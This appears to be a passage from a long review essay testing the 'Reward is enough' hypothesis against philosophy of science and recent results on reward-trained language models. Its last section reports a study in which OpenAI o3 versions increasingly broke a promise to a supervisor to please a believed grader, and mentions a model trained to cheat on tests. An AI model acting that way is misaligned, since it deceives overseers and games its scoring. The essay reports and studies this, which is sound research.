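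This reply defends the claim about specification but concedes much of the claim about teaching. Foresight also helps only if the reward is right. If the reward were song quality, a far-sighted beginner would see that practice brings more reward later, but it would still sing all day once it was good.

Byrnes's second example concerns perception. Ned, while camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Suppose a single learning rule adjusted his whole brain to make such bad experiences rarer. The rule would make camping less attractive, as intended, but also make him less likely to open his eyes at the next sound, or to recognise a spider when he saw one. Byrnes concludes that perception needs a different training signal, such as the accuracy of its predictions. His argument depends on where the reward comes from. If Ned's brain calculates it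 from what he sees, he can get more reward by seeing less. If it depended only on bites, failing to notice spiders would greatly reduce his reward.

Byrnes argues from such cases that the hypothesis faces a dilemma. If "reward" means reproductive success over generations, it is trivial that reward was enough, since evolution produced people. If it means learning from one signal within a lifetime, the claim is mostly false of animals, whose brains also use prediction, additional reward signals and circuits fixed by their genes. The second half of this argument is stronger than the first, because it is not trivial that selection would produce intelligence again, or in a different environment, and most species have never developed language.

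The evolutionary reading also lacks a definite reward. Alexander asks whether an organism with 20 weak children is fitter than one with 3 strong ones. He also imagines a mutation that increases both fertility and sensitivity to heat. Its carriers may flourish for many generations until a heatwave kills them all, so counting children as they are born would have overestimated their fitness.

Silver and colleagues leave room for the songbird's solution, because they allow an agent to use additional signals from its experience and note that its internal reward may differ from the goal its designers chose. Byrnes expects the reply that a system with many such components is still reinforcement learning, only more sophisticated, but says the article did not give him that impression. To test the single-reward version, we have to decide which signals are allowed. A strict rule would permit only signals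 calculated from the one reward, such as a value function. A looser rule would also permit general prediction of what the agent will observe next, but no signal designed for a particular ability. Byrnes's examples count against the strict version. The two-part songbird breaks the looser rule as well, but that doesn't show that every agent must.

### Can reward produce designers of learning agents?

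Alexander proposes adding the ability to design reinforcement-learning agents to the list of abilities. People can do this, so an artificial general intelligence should be able to do it too. If reward is enough for general intelligence, some environment should lead agents to acquire this ability.

In the environment he describes, the agent sees a random number k and has exactly k keystrokes to write the program for a "child" agent, together with a proof that the program is an agent. The environment then measures how good the child is and gives the parent that score as its reward, or −1 if the parent has not produced a valid child and proof. Then it picks a new k. Fixing the number of keystrokes stops the parent from getting more reward by writing many trivial children instead of fewer, better ones. Suppose a trivial child takes 10 keystrokes and scores 1, while a better one takes 100 and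 scores 2. A parent free to choose the number of keystrokes would write ten trivial children in the time needed for one better child, and get a total reward of 10 instead of 2.

The environment needs a measure of how good an agent is, and Alexander found none in the 2021 article. He suggests trying computable approximations to the Legg-Hutter measure, but is not sure they capture what Silver and colleagues mean by a powerful agent.

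Alexander also considers the cheat of rewarding an agent for typing out the code of one particular learning program. The agent would then produce a learning agent without any of the ingenuity needed to design one. This is an indicator reward, and he is right to reject it. His objection applies to every ability on the list. For example, rewarding an agent for reciting one fixed sentence would not show that reward is enough for language.

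Success in his environment would support the sufficiency claim only if the parent had learned from reward. A language model that designs good learning agents was also trained on a great deal of human research on designing them. If agents failed, a defender could still blame the measure or the algorithm, so this test needs the same preparation as the others.

### A framework that nobody can refute

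A defender may reasonably decline to specify any of this and say that the hypothesis is a framework for research. In the AIhub interview, Sutton called the single reward number his "null hypothesis" and said he would hold onto it for as long as he could. The McGill slides describe the article as a "thought experiment" about whether the pursuit of reward could be one overarching formulation of the problem.

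Lakatos explains why scientists may reasonably protect an idea in this way. He describes a *research programme* as having a hard core, which its supporters agree not to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions, which they change when predictions fail. He imagines a planet that strays from the path Newton's laws predict. Newton's followers keep the laws and propose that an unseen planet is pulling on it. They calculate where that planet must be and build a telescope to look for it. If they find nothing, they may propose that a cloud of dust hides it and send a satellite to check. They never put the laws at risk, but each time they protect them they make a new claim that could turn out to be false.

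Such persistence can be justified. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's is about 35.5, and Prout's supporters spent decades trying to show that the samples were impure. Early in the twentieth century, scientists found that chemically identical forms of an element can have different weights, so a measured weight may be an average.

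Lakatos calls a programme progressive if each new version predicts more than the last and at least some of the new predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Followers of Descartes believed that all motion comes from pushing, so they reinterpreted Newton's gravity in terms of pushes. This predicted nothing new, and Lakatos dismisses it as "a mere linguistic exercise". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* adds that a programme gets no credit for predicting what everyone already knows. The reward programme therefore gets no credit for predicting that squirrels remember where they hid their nuts. AlphaZero's success without human games counts more in its favour, because many people would not have expected it.

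So supporters of the framework may keep their core idea after a failure, but they still have to make predictions that rival frameworks don't, and some of these have to succeed. When they change an assumption, the change has to lead to a further test, as Meehl required of newly invented drives. For example, if someone adds a reward for understanding the world, as Sutton suggested in the interview, they should also predict which of two equally useless facts a person will pay to learn. The core idea itself, like biologists' assumption that organisms maximise fitness, is a rule for research and not a finding.

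Lakatos's standard sets no deadline, which is a weakness. He asks critics to be lenient with young programmes and allows defeated ones to come back. A public record of dated predictions would at least show whether a programme was making progress.

The McGill slides suggest a different slogan, "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough", but don't define either term. As a claim about sufficiency, this is less testable than the original because it rules out less. "Goals" covers everything that a reward can express and also goals that no single reward can, such as absolute priority for safety. "Interaction" adds little, because the 2021 definition of the problem already includes an agent that acts and observes the results.

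However, the new slogan suggests a good test of whether interaction is necessary. We could train two copies of a system on the same observations, letting one choose the actions while the other only receives a recording. If both then did equally well on new goals, interaction would not have been necessary for anything beyond collecting the data.

### A sample test

The pebble-collector example from "Reward is enough" can be turned into a test of sufficiency. The numbers below are one reasonable choice, and both sides would have to accept them before training began.

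| Part of the test | What the two sides fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Reward | 1 when a round pebble enters the agent's shed for the first time, and 0 otherwise |
| Environment | A simulated coast with tides, weather, carts and boats, where other characters trade, help or steal. A team with no stake in the result builds it, and the map changes regularly. |
| Agent | One published algorithm, with a list of everything built in. It may learn to predict its observations but gets no separate training in any ability. Twenty copies start from different random settings. |
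| Budget | 3 billion steps at ten per second, about as much waking experience as a person has by the age of 14 |
| Comparison system | The same network, coast and budget, with a separate training objective for each of the five abilities tested, and no reward for pebbles |
| Held-out tasks | On new maps: return to a spring last seen ten days ago (memory); reach an islet that is accessible only at low tide (planning); tell edible from poisonous shellfish (perception); cross a channel on an unfamiliar kind of raft (tool use); hide food from a watching thief (social intelligence) |
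| Failure threshold | The agents collect at least 80% as many pebbles as experienced human players, but score below 0.5 on two or more tasks. |

Counting each pebble only once stops the agent from carrying the same one in and out of the shed. For each held-out task, every system receives a new reward for that task and a million steps of practice, or about 28 hours, so that it can find out what the new goal is. An untrained copy of the network gets the same practice. The score is

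(pebble agents' result − untrained copy's result) / (comparison system's result − untrained copy's result)

Suppose the pebble agents find the spring in 60% of trials, the untrained copy in 10% and the comparison system in 90%. The score is (60 − 10)/(90 − 10), or about 0.63, so the agents pass the memory task. The score means little unless the comparison system beats the untrained copy by at least 20 percentage points. The organisers should check this for every task, and replace any that fall short, before they test the pebble agents.

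If the agents collect enough pebbles and score at least 0.5 on four or five tasks, the sufficiency claim passes for this coast. If they collect enough pebbles but fail two or more tasks, the sufficiency claim fails, and the failure can't be blamed on the algorithm. If they collect too few pebbles, the claim that this algorithm can learn within this budget fails, but we still don't know what a good pebble collector could do. An average score above 1 would also support the efficiency claim, because the single reward would have achieved more than the separate objectives with the same experience and less design work.

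Before the test, each side should write down its probability of a pass, assuming the agents collect enough pebbles. If the defender says 70% and the critic says 10%, a pass multiplies the odds in the defender's favour by 7, and a failure divides them by 3.

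## What has training AI systems by reward shown since 2021?

Researchers have trained many AI systems by reward since "Reward is enough" appeared, but few set out to test its hypothesis. Each result therefore tends to bear on only one or two of the five claims (sufficiency, robustness, necessity, efficiency and mechanism), and it often has another explanation in which reward plays a smaller part.

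### What AlphaZero's designers supplied

AlphaZero, the main example in the 2021 article, is relevant to the sufficiency claim. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), its network learns to rate moves and estimate the result of a game entirely by playing against itself.

Roitblat objects that the designers had already supplied the rules, the board encoding and the search method. In TechTalks, he compares this to old experiments in which pigeons pecked a lit disc for grain. Pigeons were later found to peck a lit disc in a dark box even without a reward, so the disc was not the arbitrary choice it had seemed. Roitblat adds that there is no evidence that AlphaZero could learn Monopoly, and that a generally intelligent system would have to find its own way to represent a problem.

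Roitblat is right that AlphaZero is no evidence of general intelligence. His objection explains its skill at Go less well, because an untrained AlphaZero has the same rules, encoding and search but plays badly. The improvement came from learning which moves led to wins. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its games without being given the rules, which are one item on Roitblat's list (Tekna lecture slides, 2021).

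The supplied parts still have to suit the game. In Nim, players take turns to remove any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play follows a short rule, which is to leave heap sizes that have an even number of 1s in every column when written in binary. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move is to take two counters from the first heap. Yet on large boards, programs of AlphaZero's type struggle to beat random play in most positions. The reward for winning is as clear in Nim as in Go, so the difference must lie in the algorithm and how it represents positions. A defender of the hypothesis can say that a better algorithm would learn Nim, but must then accept that reward explains AlphaZero's success only together with a design that happens to fit Go.

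### Many worlds, and experience alone

AlphaZero learns one game at a time. In its XLand project, also from 2021, DeepMind used reward to train agents on a huge variety of games in simulated three-dimensional worlds, and the agents could then play some games they had not trained on. This is better evidence than Go that reward can produce skill that carries over to new goals. But the designers told the agents the goal of each game and rewarded them for achieving it, so the agents practised pursuing many goals from the start. Their range of skills may come from the variety of games they trained on, whereas the sufficiency claim is about what a single simple reward can do.

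Silver is now working on something closer to that claim. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported that Silver had left to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the aim as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without any pre-training. If such a system learned language or mathematics, human text could not explain the result, which would strongly support the sufficiency claim. The system is still only a plan, so it isn't yet evidence for or against the claim.

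### Does reward teach language models anything new?

Most of the evidence since 2021 comes from language models. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text. They then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding exercises, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Scores usually rise a lot. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models had learned to solve new problems or had only become more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

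Their measure was *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
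|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The next table gives their results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 821 difficult mathematics problems that they kept out of its reward training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
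| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model trained by reward was nearly three times as likely as the base model to be right at the first attempt, but the base model solved more problems when both had 256 attempts. Of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model could solve 23 and a version trained by reward could solve 19, all of them among the 23. Training by reward does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three finished slightly above the base model's 69.1%, though the best reached only 69.7%.

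These results count against the sufficiency claim for the training methods they cover. They are also relevant to the necessity claim, because a model trained only to predict text could already solve about two thirds of these problems given enough attempts. A defender could ask whether its training text included the output of other models that had been trained by reward. Even so, the results do not refute the necessity claim, because solving mathematics problems is not goal-directed general intelligence.

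Yue and colleagues contrast language models with programs that play Go or video games, which often start without pre-training and can keep discovering new strategies. There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves, so a language model without pre-training would almost never find a correct answer and earn a reward. Pre-training makes rewards possible, but it also keeps the model close to the kinds of answer it already tends to give.

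In the same study, training a model to copy worked solutions from a stronger model raised its success rate at every number of attempts, which reward training did not. Reward still deserves some of the credit, because the stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning. The result therefore seems to be weaker evidence against the efficiency claim than it would be if the stronger model had learned without reward.

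### Is one success in 256 an ability?

We wouldn't normally say that a student can solve a problem if she gets it right once in 256 attempts, and she might have guessed. Answers in the American competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this objection and proposes counting only the problems that a model gets right in at least a given proportion of its attempts. If we set that proportion at half in the invented example, the model solves neither problem before training and one of the two afterwards.

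Yue and colleagues anticipated the worry that the base model was guessing. They read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where guesswork rarely passes a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reached a different result with a larger model. It used another language model to check the reasoning, and found that flawed solutions had inflated the base model's pass@k, while the trained model kept high scores even under the strictest check.

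Both sides therefore agree that training improves reliability, and disagree about whether greater reliability is a new ability. Reliability matters a great deal to a theory of intelligence, because a squirrel that found its nuts once in 256 searches would starve. But if reward only made the squirrel use an existing method more often, reward doesn't explain where the method came from.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) suggests that this is usual. It compares 20 released models with their starting models, all of which already reasoned at length before answering. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. On the main set of physics problems, these contributed 1.7, 2.6 and 0.3 percentage points on average. The third part did not exceed 2.1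 points on any of the four problem sets. On 144 physics problems, only a trained model had succeeded, but just 3.5% of these successes held up when Yang took more samples or read the solutions.

Some starting models had simply run out of tokens before finishing their answers. On one group of problems, they scored 44% with a limit of 4,000 tokens, while the trained models scored 68%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

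### Can reward build new methods?

Several researchers reply that training must run for longer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved a small model's performance by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles, but such gains don't show whether the abilities were new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found some support for each side. When its researchers added 2,000 steps to a run that seemed to have levelled off, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which they regard as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. In another experiment, they looked at 29 problems that a model had begun to solve after training, and the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

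The best evidence for new abilities comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled everything the model had seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a set of rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters. They trained a small model on chains of single replacements, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a particular letter. The model had room for only 256 tokens, so step-by-step solutions to harder problems didn't fit.

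On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reward training, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned shortcuts. For example, if the rules turn ae into c and bc into a, a shortcut turns bae into a in one step instead of two. Pre-training had included no such steps. By the end of reward training, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

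Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After being taught single steps, the model solved 39 of 40 short problems but rarely solved long ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it solved 57 of 160 long problems in 16 attempts each. It also used one type of shortcut that neither stage of training had required.

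This supports the sufficiency claim for one ability in a very small world. The long problems followed the same rules as the short ones, so the base model might have solved them step by step with more room, but the shortcuts were new. They also depended on the right kind of pre-training. When the model had seen replacements mostly in isolation rather than in sustained chains, reward did not reliably produce shortcuts, even when the total number of replacements was similar.

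*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the starting point matters so much. A common algorithm makes several attempts at each problem and compares the reward for each attempt with the group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its reward of 1 is above the average of 1/8, so the algorithm makes that answer more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average of 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds one time in ten will have at least one success in 57% of groups of eight, compared with only 0.8% for a model that succeeds one time in a thousand.

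Cai and colleagues tried to overcome this by adding a little imitation. In each of three rounds, they had a model imitate worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then continued reward training. Across five models, pass@256 rose to 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The result fits Roitblat's argument that reward can only select among actions that already occur.

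The disagreement between Yue and colleagues and their critics may come from differences in their base models. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reward adds abilities depends on the base model. In tests on three small language models, some had mastered every step of a task but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. Reward training worked once they had been given a modest number of examples of how to combine the steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which found that reward mostly sharpened existing behaviour, likewise describes this as a result about its own methods, "not a theorem about RL". Nearly all these studies used small open models and much less reward training than the leading companies can afford.

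How far the gains carry over to new problems helps distinguish general intelligence from conditioned skill. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reward-trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and with new structures, though some structures remained difficult. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, training produced large gains on individual mathematical skills, but these did not reliably extend to problems that combined two skills. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

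A difficulty in all this work is that nobody knows exactly what a large model was pre-trained on. *LittleLearner* (2026) proposes starting with models trained only on material from the first years of school, then testing whether training by reward can teach them more advanced mathematics. If it can, the gain could not come from advanced mathematics in the pre-training data.

### Rewards that carry no information

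So far we have assumed that a gain after reward training came from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. One reward was given by coin toss, and another was given for particular wrong answers. The table shows the gains on the standard test MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. The model scored 49.4% before training.

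| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Other models gave different results. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative, improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, needed an informative reward to improve, and spurious rewards generally left it no better or made it worse. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task.

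The five rewards in the table were very different but led to much the same ability. One was a coin toss, which can't teach mathematics. The ability was already in the model, and almost any training of this kind brought it out. A test of the robustness claim therefore has to begin with a system that lacks the ability.

Part of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing code more often. The model often works through a problem by writing computer code, which it can't run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. After training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. If the accuracy of each type of answer had stayed the same, an increase to 90% would have raised the total score from 49.4% to 57.6%. This explains about 8 of the 21.4 points the model gained from rewards assigned by coin toss, so something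 else must have improved too.

Random rewards can push a model in a particular direction. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to *clipping*, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but the limit blocks more of the upward pushes on unlikely tokens, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

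Researchers still disagree about this explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey from October, some think that clipping has too small an effect to explain the improvement and that strong models benefit for other reasons. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. The training material also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training used mathematical questions, but hardly improved its mathematics when the training used general conversation.

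### The test questions had leaked

Another explanation is that the model had memorised the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time, and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. Llama3.1-8B completed only 3.8%. Neither model completed any question from a set published after the Qwen model. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in the Qwen model's training text.

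Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and repeated the reward training. Only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the effect to particular layers inside the models, which seem to switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

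Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage, not mathematical strength, is the main reason spurious rewards work. This may be too simple, because clipping could also contribute, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the matter as unsettled. But their experiment also supports the case for reward, because on the new problems only correct rewards took the model beyond what it could do before.

### Why a control reward is necessary

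Random rewards serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, because they show how much a model improves when the reward carries no information. Training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, but training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. At most 7.7 points can therefore count as evidence that the model learned from being right. On the new arithmetic problems, random rewards brought no reliable gain, so the whole improvement from correct rewards can count as evidence.

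A gain of 20 points on MATH-500 is by itself almost no evidence that a model learned from the reward (the Bayes factor is close to 1). The Bayes factor is much larger if the gain appears with correct rewards and disappears with random ones.

A better prompt is another useful control. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that adding one worked example to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500 without any training, a larger gain than it made from rewards assigned by coin toss. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims reward training improved a model's reasoning should at least show that it beats this kind of prompting.

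The need for such controls depends on what the system could do before reward training. AlphaZero started with no habits of good play, so random rewards could not have brought any out. The letter-replacement model had never seen a shortcut. But a large language model has been trained on a substantial part of what people have written, so almost any ability it shows after reward training may have been there already.

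### Do trained models pursue their score?

The mechanism claim is about why a system behaves as it does, so higher test scores can't show whether it is true. A model that acts to get a high score and one that acts to fulfil its user's request will behave alike whenever fulfilling the request earns a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its answers.

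Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the leaders of OpenAI prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. If the model has a fixed habit, both copies should break the promise equally often. If it follows its developers' preferences, the copy that thinks they value honesty should break it less often. If it follows the grader's preferences, that same copy should break it more often, because it also thinks the grader rewards finishing the task.

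Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reward training, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader rather than its developers, and often said so explicitly in its written reasoning. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. In a separate set of programming tasks, the models also became more likely to adopt whatever coding style they thought the grader preferred. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and did not mention a grader, the models' behaviour changed much less over training. This suggests that they had not just become more responsive to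 documents in general.

This is good evidence for the mechanism claim in these models and tasks. Turner's warning that reward training need not produce agents that aim at reward still holds, but in this case more training brought the model closer to aiming at it. Similarly, the average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests for reward.

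The results don't show whether the models pursue approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to themselves. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking in either case, as long as its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. They also expect the tendency to vary with the situation, so a model might reason about graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The versions of o3 they tested differ from the one OpenAI released, which had safety training.

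A negative result also does not show that expected scores have no influence on a model's behaviour. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 identified the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. Another model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.
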